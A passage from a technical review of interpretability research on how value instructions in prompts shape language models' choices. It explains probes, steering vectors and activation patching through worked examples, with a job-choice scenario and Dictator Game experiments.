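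Zhang and colleagues think this contrast suggests that abstract values are "stable anchors" inside the model that steering can't easily move. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, may be that the models were already almost certain about the abstract texts, judging some clearly relevant and others clearly irrelevant. Raising a logit difference by 1 moves a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% only to 99.6%. The researchers had removed stories and decisions on which the model strongly favored one answer, so the remaining ones started near 50%, where the same change in logit difference changes the probability most. A fair comparison would report logit differences for all three tests, or use abstract texts on which the model is undecided.

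Removing these items also limits the finding about decisions to situations where the model had no strong preference. It provides little evidence about situations like the job example, where the default favours staying. Measuring the answer by its letter adds some noise. For example, when asked whether to accept a free dessert when full, Llama3-8B without steering answered "A", the option to accept, but then gave the wording of the option to decline.

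The largest gap for this question is that none of the steering prompts told the model to act on a value; steering replaced the instruction. The experiment supports the claim that steering along the probe's direction changes decisions, but it can't show that an instruction to be curious would change the activations along that direction, or that the model's choice would depend on that change.

### Reversing the priority on a fixed request

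Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, did include the instruction. They studied ten values, such as honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy and autonomy, in five models. They kept the user's request the same and changed a clause in the system prompt to reverse which of two values took priority. In one case, the user wants to knock down a wasp nest without professional help. One version of the clause tells the model to protect against harm first, even if the answer is less complete, and the other tells it to give the fully useful answer, even at some risk. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each response preserved each value. The outcome was the difference between the two values' scores, and Che and Wu dropped responses where the scores differed by less than 15 points.

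A separate probe for every pair of values could predict these outcomes without the pairs having anything in common. Che and Wu therefore tested a stricter hypothesis, in which each value i has its own loading λᵢ and the model's leaning between two values is

margin(i, j) = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · (A h)

where h is the standardised activation and A is a small set of directions shared by all the values. A positive margin favours value i. In the main version, A is a single direction, so A h is just a position along one axis and each loading is one number. Suppose the position is 2 and the loadings are 0.4 for harmlessness, 0.1 for honesty and −0.3 for helpfulness. The margin is then 0.6 for harmlessness over honesty, 0.8 for honesty over helpfulness and 1.4 for harmlessness over helpfulness. The first two add up to the third, as the formula requires.

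Che and Wu fit a direction for each pair, take the axis that these directions most share, and choose loadings whose differences reproduce the directions' positions along that axis. They can then compose a readout for a pair without using any of that pair's outcomes.

They score these composed readouts by within-orientation AUROC, which is computed separately for each version of the clause and then averaged, so that identifying the version alone cannot raise the score. Suppose a model stays in the agency job in 80 of 100 runs under "security" and 30 of 100 under "stimulation". A predictor that gives every security run the same high score and every stimulation run the same low score has an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting "stay" over all 200 runs, even though it uses only the instruction. Within either set of 100 runs, its scores are all tied and its AUROC is 0.5. An average above 0.5 must therefore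 come from differences between requests or between responses.

The composed readouts averaged 0.69 to 0.81 across the five models. They did nearly as well as readouts trained on the left-out pair when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, but did worse when both were protective values, such as fairness and privacy. These figures use activations averaged over the whole response, so they partly reflect the text that Kimi K2.6 later judged.

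A second test uses the activations at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything. It covers three pairs in three sizes of Qwen2.5. The axis comes from other pairs, but its weight is set using outcomes for the target pair. Unlike in the first test, the AUROC pools both versions of the clause. In the table, a "constitution" states the priority as one of eleven clauses, and a "single instruction" states it alone.

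| Model | How the prompt gives the priority | Activations | Text classifier | Clause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Constitution | 0.819 | 0.695 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Single instruction | 0.789 | 0.677 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Constitution | 0.855 | 0.692 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single instruction | 0.858 | 0.688 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Constitution | 0.883 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Single instruction | 0.860 | 0.701 | 0.707 |

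Predictions from the prompt's activations scored 0.79 to 0.88, against 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier given the request's text and the clause's orientation. A value probe should provide this kind of evidence, predicting the outcome better than the instruction and text alone. However, the text classifier was a weak baseline. It counted words and pairs of words, and with only 20 to 50 requests per pair for both training and testing, it did no better than the clause on its own. Sentence embeddings like those of Choo and colleagues would have been a stronger baseline. Once the whole response was available, the word-counting classifier scored 0.83 to 0.86, close to the activations' 0.87 to 0.92.

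These readouts seem to measure an inclination that the request itself produces, which an instruction might or might not change, so they should not be taken as detecting the instructed value. Before fitting a direction, Che and Wu subtract the average activation for each version of the clause, which removes the clause's average effect. They add the clause back only as a constant when they convert the readout into a probability. The readout therefore predicts which way the model will go on a particular request, given the clause. The readouts also worked on requests with no priority clause, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 before generation, compared with 0.47 to 0.54 for text. A direct test would be to compare each request under the two clauses and check whether the readout changes most where the outcome changes most.

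It is also doubtful that the axis distinguishes ten values. With a single axis, the sign of the gap between two loadings affects how the readout ranks responses at a given layer, but its size doesn't. For a left-out pair, the other pairs therefore determine the axis and which end favours which value. Che and Wu interpret the axis mainly as a broad contrast between helpfulness or autonomy and the protective values. Removing a refusal direction from the activations left most of the predictive signal in place, so the axis isn't simply a tendency to refuse.

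Che and Wu used the original ten pairs to predict how honesty and fairness would each stand relative to privacy, before collecting data on either comparison, and both predictions had the wrong sign. A readout with the wrong sign ranks responses backwards, which turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. Privacy had appeared in only one of the ten pairs, with autonomy, and fairness in only one, with helpfulness, so little evidence determined their loadings. When Che and Wu resampled the requests, the sign for honesty and privacy was wrong 88% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B and 85% in Mistral-7B. Adding six pairs of protective values raised agreement on the sign to 97% in Qwen2.5-14B but only to 51% in Mistral-7B, where the loadings still gave almost no guidance on which end of the axis favoured privacy.

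Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B along their directions. For every token of the prompt and response, they fixed the layer-12 activation's position along the chosen direction at a high or low value, then compared the judged outcomes. On a scale from −100 to 100, the two settings differed by an average of 42.8 points over eight pairs for composed directions, 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself, and 3.2 for random directions. Incoherent text is unlikely to explain the difference, because responses scored 85 out of 100 for coherence under the composed directions and 88 under the random ones. However, Che and Wu had used some of the same requests to choose the layer and steering strength, which may have made the effect look larger.

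Directions fitted to one pair usually worked on the others too. When Che and Wu applied each of ten pair-fitted directions to the other nine pairs, 86% of the 90 combinations moved the outcome the expected way by more than 10 points. In the same comparison, the shared axis moved outcomes by 52.1 points on average and the pairs' own directions by 50.4. An experimenter who steers "towards privacy" may therefore be making the model more protective in general.

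These swings come from requests without a clause saying which value comes first. They show that the model's trade-offs are sensitive to the direction, but not that a priority clause works by moving the activation along it. To test that, researchers could give the model both versions of the clause while holding the activation at the same position along the direction. If reversing the clause still changed the outcome as much as before, the clause would have to act through something else.

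## Does swapping activations between two instructions change the choice?

Changing an instruction while holding an activation fixed, as suggested for Che and Wu's priority clauses, is half of a method called causal mediation analysis. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied it to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and explain it with a drug example. The drug affects patients' health directly, but it also gives them headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. To find out how much of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin (the mediator), a researcher would need to know how patients would do if they took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Nobody can observe the same patient under both conditions. Researchers can make the equivalent comparison in a language model, because they can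 run the same prompt repeatedly and overwrite any activation. The change of instruction corresponds to the drug, an activation to the aspirin, and the action choice to the patient's health.

For the job example, activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the security prompt. Record the logit difference between "stay" and "go", and store the activation z at a chosen layer and token position.
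2. Run the model on the stimulation prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the stimulation prompt again, but overwrite z with the stored activation. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered state, and record the new logit difference.

If y is the logit difference, then

total effect = y(security) − y(stimulation)

patched effect = y(stimulation, with z from security) − y(stimulation)

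fraction recovered = patched effect / total effect

In the earlier example, y was 3 under security and 1 under stimulation, so the total effect is 2. If the patch raises y from 1 to 1.8, the patched effect is 0.8 and the fraction recovered is 40%. The fraction can be negative or exceed 100%, because some components counteract the behaviour that others produce. The fraction means little when the total effect is small, because even a small disturbance is then large by comparison.

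Vig and colleagues used the patched effect, which they call the indirect effect, to study gender bias in GPT-2. In one test, a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as a nurse and a farmer. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads (the separate units of attention, 12 in each layer) together had as much effect as all 144. The sum of the heads' separate effects was also close to their joint effect, differing by between 0.7% and 11.3% across models. The effects may not add up this way for value instructions, given Kadu and colleagues' warning about combining single-site results.

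### Patching in both directions

The reverse experiment copies stimulation's activation into the security run. Suppose y then falls from 3 to 1.5. The reverse patched effect is 1.5, or 75% of the total, although the forward patch recovered only 40%. These results are compatible. The total effect splits exactly into the reverse patched effect and a direct effect, which is what the change of instruction does while z stays at its stimulation value:

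total effect = direct effect + reverse patched effect

2 = (1.5 − 1) + (3 − 1.5)

This equation doesn't include the forward patch. The two patches are guaranteed to give the same number only if z contributes the same amount regardless of what else is in the run.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with logic gates. In the job example, two activations, A and B, might both carry the instruction, and a later component might read them and favour staying.

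| The component favours staying if | Copy security's A into the stimulation run | Copy stimulation's A into the security run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both signal security | No effect | Removes the preference for staying |
| A or B signals security | Creates the preference for staying | No effect |

An experimenter who patches in only one direction could miss A altogether.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that if patching in an activation restores a behaviour, that activation is sufficient for it, and that if replacing an activation breaks a behaviour, the original activation is necessary for it. They compare a prompt that produces the behaviour with a corrupted prompt that doesn't. With two value instructions, neither prompt is corrupted, so one patched run supports both descriptions. If patching the stimulation activation into the security run weakens the preference for staying, then the security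 activation was necessary for the full preference, and the stimulation activation was sufficient to weaken it.

"Sufficient" and "necessary" are weaker here than in logic. An activation is sufficient only together with everything else in the run that receives it. It is necessary only if nothing else makes up for its loss, and networks often contain components that do. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components replaced about 70% of a missing contribution. A head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would then seem to add only 0.6.

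Whether a component is necessary can also depend on how the model answers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) used patching to find the attention heads that Gemma-4-26B, a model that reads images, uses to match pictures by the relation between their parts. With the three strongest heads set to zero, the model's accuracy fell to chance when it answered directly, but was 100% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The same could happen with an instructed value if the model restates it in its reasoning.

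### Which comparisons a patch needs

The simplest control is to copy an activation back into the run it came from. If the output changes, either the code is faulty or the copying loses information. Copying can lose information when researchers patch sparse autoencoder features, because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activation it decomposes.

Other controls test whether any patch of similar size would have the same effect. Researchers can swap an equal number of randomly chosen features, ideally ones whose values differ as much between the two runs as those of the original features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends inserting an unrelated state. For the job example, this might be an activation from a request for a recipe. Researchers can also insert an activation from a different wording of the same instruction, which should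 leave the choice roughly unchanged.

The prompts determine what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with the language. Similarly, patching between "security" and "stimulation" can find components that distinguish the two values, but it will miss any component that responds the same way to every value instruction, even if the model's choice depends on it. To find such a component, researchers would need to patch from a prompt without an instruction.

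Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the outcome with the logit difference rather than probabilities, but they warn that a patch can change the logit difference just by damaging the run. Damage tends to flatten the probabilities, which pulls the logit difference towards 0. In the job example, this could explain a fall from 3 to 1.5 in the security run but not a rise from 1 to 1.8 in the stimulation run. Patching in both directions therefore helps to distinguish damage from a real transfer of the value.

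### A generous and a selfish player

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) patched activations between two instructions in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, published in April and revised in October. They used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received the system prompt "You are a generous decision maker" or "You are a selfish decision maker", and the prompts were otherwise identical. The model then had to divide $100 by replying with only a whole number, the amount for the other player.

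They calculated the mean amount given from the model's next-token probabilities instead of sampling replies. They took the ten most probable next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the model gives $50 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, the mean is $40.

Llama gave an average of 49.1% of the money under "generous" and 22.1% under "selfish", a gap of 27.0 percentage points. With no persona in the prompt, it gave 46.4%, already an almost equal split. The word "generous" added only 2.7 points to this default, while "selfish" removed 24.3, or 90% of the gap.

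Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not patch whole activations. They used sparse autoencoders with 64 features for every number in the activation, which let them swap some features and leave the rest alone. To find features related to the contrast, they took the activation h at the last token of each prompt and gave every feature i an attribution score:

Aᵢ = (h under "generous" − h under "selfish") · dᵢ

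where dᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1. Suppose h is (4.2, 2.6) under "generous" and (3, 1) under "selfish". The difference is (1.2, 1.6), and its dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2. A positive score means that the activation extends further along the feature's direction under "generous".

The score measures a difference in activations, not an effect on giving. It can be high even for a feature whose own value is the same in both runs, if its direction overlaps with those of features that did change. Patching such a feature would have no effect because it would replace the value with an identical one.

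Zhang, Wang and colleagues then screened the features on eight more pairs of prompts. Three pairs changed the sum of money, three replaced one or both adjectives ("prosocial" for "generous", "egoistic" for "selfish"), and two reworded the task. A feature passed if, on all nine pairs, it was among the 1,000 active features in its layer with the largest absolute scores and its score had the same sign. They ranked the features that passed by average absolute score and kept the top 2,048.

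Next they labeled these features using the psychological terms "System 1", for fast, intuitive thinking, and "System 2", for slow deliberation. A feature counted as System 1 if it was relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions, and as System 2 if it was relatively more active on arithmetic, logic and multi-step questions. They set aside many features that were too rarely active to classify, sorted the rest into thirds on this measure, and called the middle third ambiguous. The System 1 and System 2 groups together contained 655 features, so roughly half of the 2,048 must have gone unclassified.

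They patched in both directions, leaving out the first and last layers. These are the results of copying feature values from the selfish run into the generous one:

| Features patched | Fall in giving (points) | Share of the 27.0-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 10.3 | 38% |
| System 1 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Random | 0.6 | 2% |

This is good evidence that some of the difference between the two instructions reaches the choice through the System 2 features. Damage that spread the probabilities evenly from $0 to $100 would leave the mean near $50, so it can't easily explain the fall from 49.1% to 38.8%. It could more easily explain the rise in giving in the selfish run. The shares are measured in money, though, and the corresponding shares of the change in logits may be different.

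The result is more informative about selfishness than about generosity. If the patch had only removed the effect of the word "generous", giving should have fallen to about 46.4%, the level with no persona. That would explain 2.7 of the 10.3 points, about a quarter. The rest must come from something the patch brought in from the selfish run. Researchers could study the two instructions separately by patching from the run without a persona into each of the others, but the total effect for "generous" would be so small that the fraction recovered would be hard to interpret.

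The random control is also limited. Its features came from the unclassified candidates, which had passed the same screen but were rarely active on the benchmark questions. Their small effect shows that a high attribution score isn't enough for a feature to move the choice. The control didn't test features that changed as much as the System 2 features but had nothing to do with generosity or selfishness.

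Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that their labels are descriptive and don't establish human-like processes. Arithmetic questions often have numerical answers, as does the Dictator Game, and one of the System 2 features promotes the tokens "zero" and "0". In all nine prompt pairs, a larger number also means more for the other player. Some of these features may therefore encode the numerical answer rather than the instructed value, which would be a simpler explanation than deliberation. Asking the model how much it wants to keep would help distinguish the answer from the value.

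The patch leaves 62% of the gap unexplained. This remainder could depend on ambiguous or unclassified features, or on parts of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't capture. The word "generous" also stays in the prompt, and attention in later layers can still use it.

The evidence covers one model and one pair of persona words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used nine pairs of prompts to choose the features but patched only the original pair, so the 10.3 points are a single measurement. They didn't choose the features by their effect on giving, so the test is less circular than it might seem. But we can't tell from this result whether the same features would matter under "charitable" and "greedy", or under a description of generosity that avoids the word. To find out, researchers would have to choose features on some pairs and patch them on others.

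### From patching to steering in games

To test other situations, Zhang, Wang and colleagues turned the 655 features into a steering vector for each layer:

f = sum over features of (value under "generous" − value under "selfish") × dᵢ

They added a multiple of f to the activations while the model read prompts without a persona. One prompt was the Trust Game, in which the model decides how much of $100 to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with steering towards generosity and 2.8% with steering towards selfishness. The vector therefore also affects choices in prompts other than those that produced it. However, people also send money in this game because they expect some of it back, so greater optimism about the partner would have the same effect as greater generosity.

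As a placebo test, they applied the vector to three arithmetic puzzles. In one, the model has to find the price of a ball when a bat and the ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. A vector that simply shifts numerical answers should affect these puzzles too. But unchanged answers would be only weak evidence against such a shift, because the model may already give the correct answer a probability close to 1, as with the abstract texts in *BACH-V*. A more sensitive placebo would be a task with no correct answer, such as choosing any number from 0 to 100.

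Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5-7B in the Dictator Game with a vector derived from other situations. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas with five prefixes that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. The vector was the difference between the average activations over altruistic and non-altruistic responses. Adding it at layer 20 of 28 raised mean giving from $15 to as much as $55, at a strength of 3.

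Steering against altruism worked less well. Weak steering reduced generosity slightly, but at strengths below −2 the model offered more money in the Dictator and Ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. Strong steering may also have disrupted the model more generally. They report that responses became less coherent at high strengths in either direction, and flatter probabilities across the possible offers would pull a low offer towards the middle.

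Llama without a persona behaved almost as it did under "generous". In Sun and Zhang's games, however, Qwen's activations and altruism ratings without a prefix were close to those under the selfish prefixes. Patching between the same minimal pair could therefore mainly measure the effect of the selfish instruction in Llama and of the altruistic instruction in Qwen. An experiment needs a run without an instruction to show which effect it is measuring.

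Sun and Zhang also found that the model's language and its choices could diverge. In a game where the model decides how much to pay a player it has harmed, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings of the responses tripled as the vector's strength rose from 0 to 5, but the payment rose by only half. With a separate vector for forgiveness, the ratings rose while choices in several games became less forgiving. In the Trust Game, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only around $30. A researcher who scored only the tone of the responses would have concluded that the vectors worked.

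Unlike the steering experiments in *BACH-V*, their study showed that altruistic prefixes moved the model's activations along the vector in games that hadn't been used to build it. Together with the steering results, this makes it plausible that the instruction works through this direction. But the researchers averaged the activations over the response, so the averages partly reflect altruistic text the model had already written. They also didn't hold the position along the vector fixed while changing the prefix, which a mediation test requires.

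Steering can't replace that test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that steering may work on an activation that has the same value for every input. Swapping that activation between two prompts would change nothing. Neither altruism vector is such a case, because both come from differences between runs. But a vector built this way can still have a large effect on the choice even when the instruction itself acts mostly through other pathways in the model.

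Other studies steer models in similar games. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reduced the average probability of defection by 28 percentage points by steering with a sparse autoencoder feature for good-faith negotiation. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) extracted and manipulated vectors for changes to a character in the Dictator Game, such as from male to female.

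A more precise measure of the choice would help in all of these experiments, because giving half the money, as Llama did, might reflect either generosity or a preference for equal shares. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have six models choose between two ways of dividing money, using 240 sets of payoffs. For example, one option might give each player $40, and the other might give the model $40 and its partner $60. A player who wants equal shares takes the first, while one who cares about total welfare takes the second. Researchers could patch activations between instructions and check which of these preferences changes.

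### Patching when the answer is long

A logit difference works for a letter or an amount, but not directly for a page of advice. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, replace the two possible answers with two complete responses. One of their tasks uses system prompts that differ in one word, "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse". They first let the model respond to both. Then they run the prose prompt, patch in one attention head's output from the verse run, and calculate

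score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched score, so its result isn't a patched effect in the earlier sense. Subtracting that score wouldn't change the ranking, because it is the same for every head.

To test the ranking, they steered the highest-scoring heads in three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, on refusal, sycophancy and verse. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. A faster approximation of patching, which estimates every head's score from two forward passes and one backward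 pass, also reached 40%. Heads chosen by setting each one to zero and measuring the loss reached 26%.

The advantage over probes wasn't consistent. With one steering method, probes did better on verse in Qwen (45% against 20%) and in SOLAR (33% against 13%). Success on new datasets also varied, from 10–30% for sycophancy to 20–80% for verse. For some models and tasks, steering every head at once worked as well as steering the chosen heads. Successful steering is therefore a useful test of where to intervene, but weak evidence that the chosen heads are the ones that normally carry the instruction.

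Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not study values, but their method would suit the job example if the model wrote a full letter of advice. One letter would recommend staying and talk about stability, and the other would recommend going and talk about adventure. Most of the tokens in each letter would not state the recommendation, so a head that affected only the vocabulary could score highly. Researchers could avoid this by giving both letters the same neutral opening and comparing only the probabilities of the words that state the recommendation.

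## How does an instruction get from the prompt to the chosen option?

In the job example, the word "security" is near the start of the prompt, and the model computes its answer at the last position, perhaps hundreds of tokens later. On a multiple-choice question, the instruction plausibly affects the answer in five steps. The early layers process the instruction, attention copies its content to later positions, this information changes how the model represents the situation, the model selects an option based on the option's content, and it then finds that option's letter. Most experiments on these steps gave models a task or a role rather than a value, so applying their results to values is an inference.

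The order of the prompt determines how an instruction can affect the choice. A token position can't use information from later positions, so an instruction placed after the job description and the options can't change their activations. It can only affect what information the model later takes from them. If the instruction comes first, as in a system prompt, the model can already use it to judge each option while reading.

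### Reading the instruction and passing it on

Models seem to gather an instruction's content at the punctuation mark that ends it. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, such as naming an animal's usual colour or stating whether it can fly. They stored the activation at the instruction's last token and patched it into a run where a filler token replaced the whole instruction. Patching two layers together improved the correct answer's rank by more than the sum of the improvements from patching each alone. On the flying task, for example, patching layers 3 and 7 together worked well, but patching either alone worked much less well.

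The study's main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, exaggerates how far the combined effect of two patches exceeds the sum of their separate effects. If each patch alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, each adds 1/10 − 1/100 = 0.09. If the two together move it to rank 1, they add 0.99, over five times the sum. However, Bigoulaeva and colleagues report the same pattern in the logits, which don't have this distortion.

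Patching the instruction's last token at a single layer can have little effect, probably because later tokens attend to that token at several layers. A patch at layer 7 comes too late to affect attention in earlier layers. After a patch at layer 3, the model has to compute the following layers at that position without the rest of the instruction. So a small effect from patching the end of "You value security" at one layer doesn't show that the position is unimportant.

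Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, traced how a role described in the prompt affects the model's answer. Each prompt first described the model as, for example, a "capable" or an "unreliable" search assistant, then gave a query and a document, and ended with the instruction to judge whether the document was relevant. Using ten pairs of roles and 100 examples, they copied activations from the positive-role run into the negative-role run, one part of the prompt at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying activations had the most effect at the role's tokens in the lower layers and at the last token in the higher layers. In the middle layers, copying them at the closing instruction had a moderate effect.

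No single attention head accounted for much of this effect. The strongest one reported recovered 12% of the difference between the roles. The role began to interact with the closing instruction at an earlier layer in Mistral-7B than in Llama, and only around layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a layer number found in one model doesn't reliably apply to another.

Because the content moves in stages, blocking one connection may not stop it. Some experimenters prevent the last position from attending to an earlier part of the prompt and measure how the answer changes. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) does this in models that also take images, and explains that the tokens in between already hold a copy of the blocked content, so the last position can still read it from them. In the job example, the line breaks and the word "Answer" could all carry "security" to the last position. The test therefore measures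 only what the last position gains by reading the instruction directly.

### Changing how the model represents the scenario

In the search experiment, the role came before the document, so the model could have represented the document differently under each role. But copying the document's activations between the two runs changed almost nothing. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing a base OLMo 2 model with a fine-tuned version of it as both read the same textbook summaries. The activations at the summaries did not carry the difference between the two models at any of the 12 layers tested. When copied into the base model, the activations at the instruction before the summaries carried 34% to 48% of the difference in layers 6 to 10.

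These results may not extend to values. A model can play an unreliable assistant by judging the document as usual and then giving the wrong answer. An instructed value, however, changes which facts matter, such as the agency post being permanent (for security) or the start-up being new (for stimulation). The model could mark the relevant fact as it reads, or it could represent both facts regardless of the instruction and choose between them at the end.

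Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked how complicated the change is. They kept a text or image the same and varied the question in front of it, for instance from the text's topic to the emotion it expresses. For each layer, they looked for one formula that would turn the last token's activation under the first prompt into its activation under the second. Two of the candidates were

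translation: x + b

affine map: Mx + b

where x is the activation, b is a fixed vector and M is a fixed matrix. Neither b nor M depends on the text. Adding a steering vector is a translation.

In the job example, suppose one number in the activation measures the preference for staying, and later layers use only that number. When the instructed value is "stimulation", the number is −1 whether or not the agency is about to close. When it is "security", the number should be 2 if the agency is stable and −2 if it is closing. Adding a constant to −1 can't produce both 2 and −2. But if the activation also records how stable the agency is, a matrix can copy that information into the number that later layers use.

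Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps on some texts and images and tested them on others, in three language models and three models that also take images. Translation explained the largest share of the change in activations. When they replaced the activation at one layer with its translated version, the model's responses moved substantially towards those it gives to the second prompt. But a translation can't change the distances between the activations for different texts. An affine map was the simplest map that nearly reproduced the second prompt's grouping of the texts, for example by emotion instead of topic, and it brought the responses closer still. Moving to a nonlinear map improved the grouping less than moving to an affine map had. These results cover only the last token, so they don't show whether the activations at the text itself changed.

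Usama and Chang, whose probes identified the category of a system prompt at every layer, also measured how much the prompt changed each layer. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among a query's tokens with and without the system prompt. A score of 1 means the pattern is the same, and they counted a layer as changed if it scored below 0.95. Averaged over 14 models, personas changed 50.3% of layers and safety instructions 7.3%, compared with 4.9% for near-empty prompts. An instruction to value security partly resembles both a persona and a safety rule, so its effect could fall anywhere in this range.

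The measure also can't detect a constant shift in activations. It subtracts the average activation over the tokens before making the comparison, so an instruction that added the same vector at every token would score a perfect 1. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that such a shift accounts for much of a prompt's effect, at least at the last token. A low score for safety instructions therefore doesn't show that they barely change the model's computation.

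To test whether the layers most changed by a system prompt affect the output, Usama and Chang replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of 17 models, this altered the proportion of code-like lines in the output more than replacing the five least changed layers did. However, each model answered only ten queries, all about coding. The comparison also favors the most changed layers, because the replacement activations in the least changed layers are probably the most similar to the originals. The result supports the idea that system prompts act through particular layers, but it gives little guidance on where to look for a value.

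### Selecting an option by its content

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied the closest parallel to a value that changes the choice in a fixed scenario. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, a question about it, and an instruction either to rely on the statement or to ignore it. The right answer was therefore London or Paris, depending on the instruction. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of the task and then patched the outputs of its attention layers at the last position.

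Patching layers 12 to 16 reliably switched the answer in both directions. When the patch switched the model to the statement's answer, the probability of that answer in the intermediate activations stayed low until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use, and that later layers, especially layer 24, retrieve the answer from that source.

They then trained a single direction at layer 16 so that swapping the activation's position along it would switch the answer. With the instruction removed from the prompt, they set this position to 6 for "use the statement" and −6 for "ignore it". The model gave the right answer in both conditions for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same two settings produced different answers to different questions, so the direction can't simply contain the answer. Without any intervention,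 the instruction also moved the activation along this direction, and models with a clearer shift performed better on the task (correlation 0.908).

Setting one position is hardly more complicated than a translation, but it was enough here because later layers handled what was specific to each question. This may be why Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that translation dominated in early layers, while more flexible maps contributed mainly in middle and late ones. An instructed value might likewise produce a constant shift in the middle layers that leads later layers to weigh the two jobs differently. But relying on a statement or ignoring it is a choice between two sources, and the answer is often a word the model can copy, whereas deciding which job is more secure requires a judgment about the situation. The fine-tuning is less of a concern, since the same direction gave 73% in the original instruction-tuned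 model, without examples of the task.

A model that has the instruction still needs a way to apply it to the options. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Llama-70B. An attention head forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each earlier position. The stronger the match, the more the head reads from that position. When the model had to find the fruit in a list, certain heads in the middle layers formed queries that matched the fruit's key. Sharma and colleagues copied these queries into a run where the model had to find the vehicle in a different list. In 86.3% of cases, the model chose the fruit in the new list instead. The two lists had no items in common, so the copied queries can't have carried over the answer from the first list.

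The same heads also picked out people by profession (83.6%) and, less reliably, by nationality (50.4%), but almost never picked out rhyming words (4.1%). They seem to select by meaning rather than sound. An instructed value could act as a similar criterion, with the heads selecting secure options instead of fruits. However, security can depend on circumstances in a way that being a fruit does not, since the agency post is secure only if the agency stays open.

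These transfers worked when the question came after the list but worked poorly when it came first. In that case, the model relied more on checking each item as it read it and storing the result in that item's activations. Value instructions usually come first, so the model may mark "stay in the post" as the secure option before it reaches the last position. Patching the queries at the end would then miss most of the value's effect.

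### Turning the chosen option into a letter

When a model answers with a letter, it must also match its chosen option to that letter, a step unrelated to values. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this step in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 four-option school science questions. They trained probes to identify the winning option from activations after the end of the list. In the original prompts, the first option is always A and the second always B, so the probes could be detecting either the option's place in the list or its letter. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, and applied the same probes without retraining them.

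At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers still identified the winning option's place but no longer its letter. Near the end of the prompt, probes in the late layers identified its letter but not its place. If the options in the job example were relabelled "(B) stay" and "(A) go", the activations after the list would indicate the first option, and those just before the answer would indicate B. Wong and colleagues conclude that models first select a winner by its content and then bind it to a letter.

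The patching results support the second stage better than the first. Copying only the part of the activation that the probe reads had a negligible effect at the line break and at the word "Answer", but a strong one at the opening bracket immediately before the letter. The probe can find the winner early, but there is no evidence that the model uses it at those early positions in the form the probe reads.

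At the line break after each option, copying the whole activation between options with the same content recovered 70% to 102% of the effect on the answer's logit. Copying only the direction that separates correct from incorrect options recovered a negative amount or almost nothing when the options were matched by content, but 38% to 87% when they were matched by letter. Some information tied to the letters therefore seems to be present before the model has finished reading the options, and the two stages may overlap. The results also come from two fairly small models and from questions that have a correct answer, unlike a choice between jobs.

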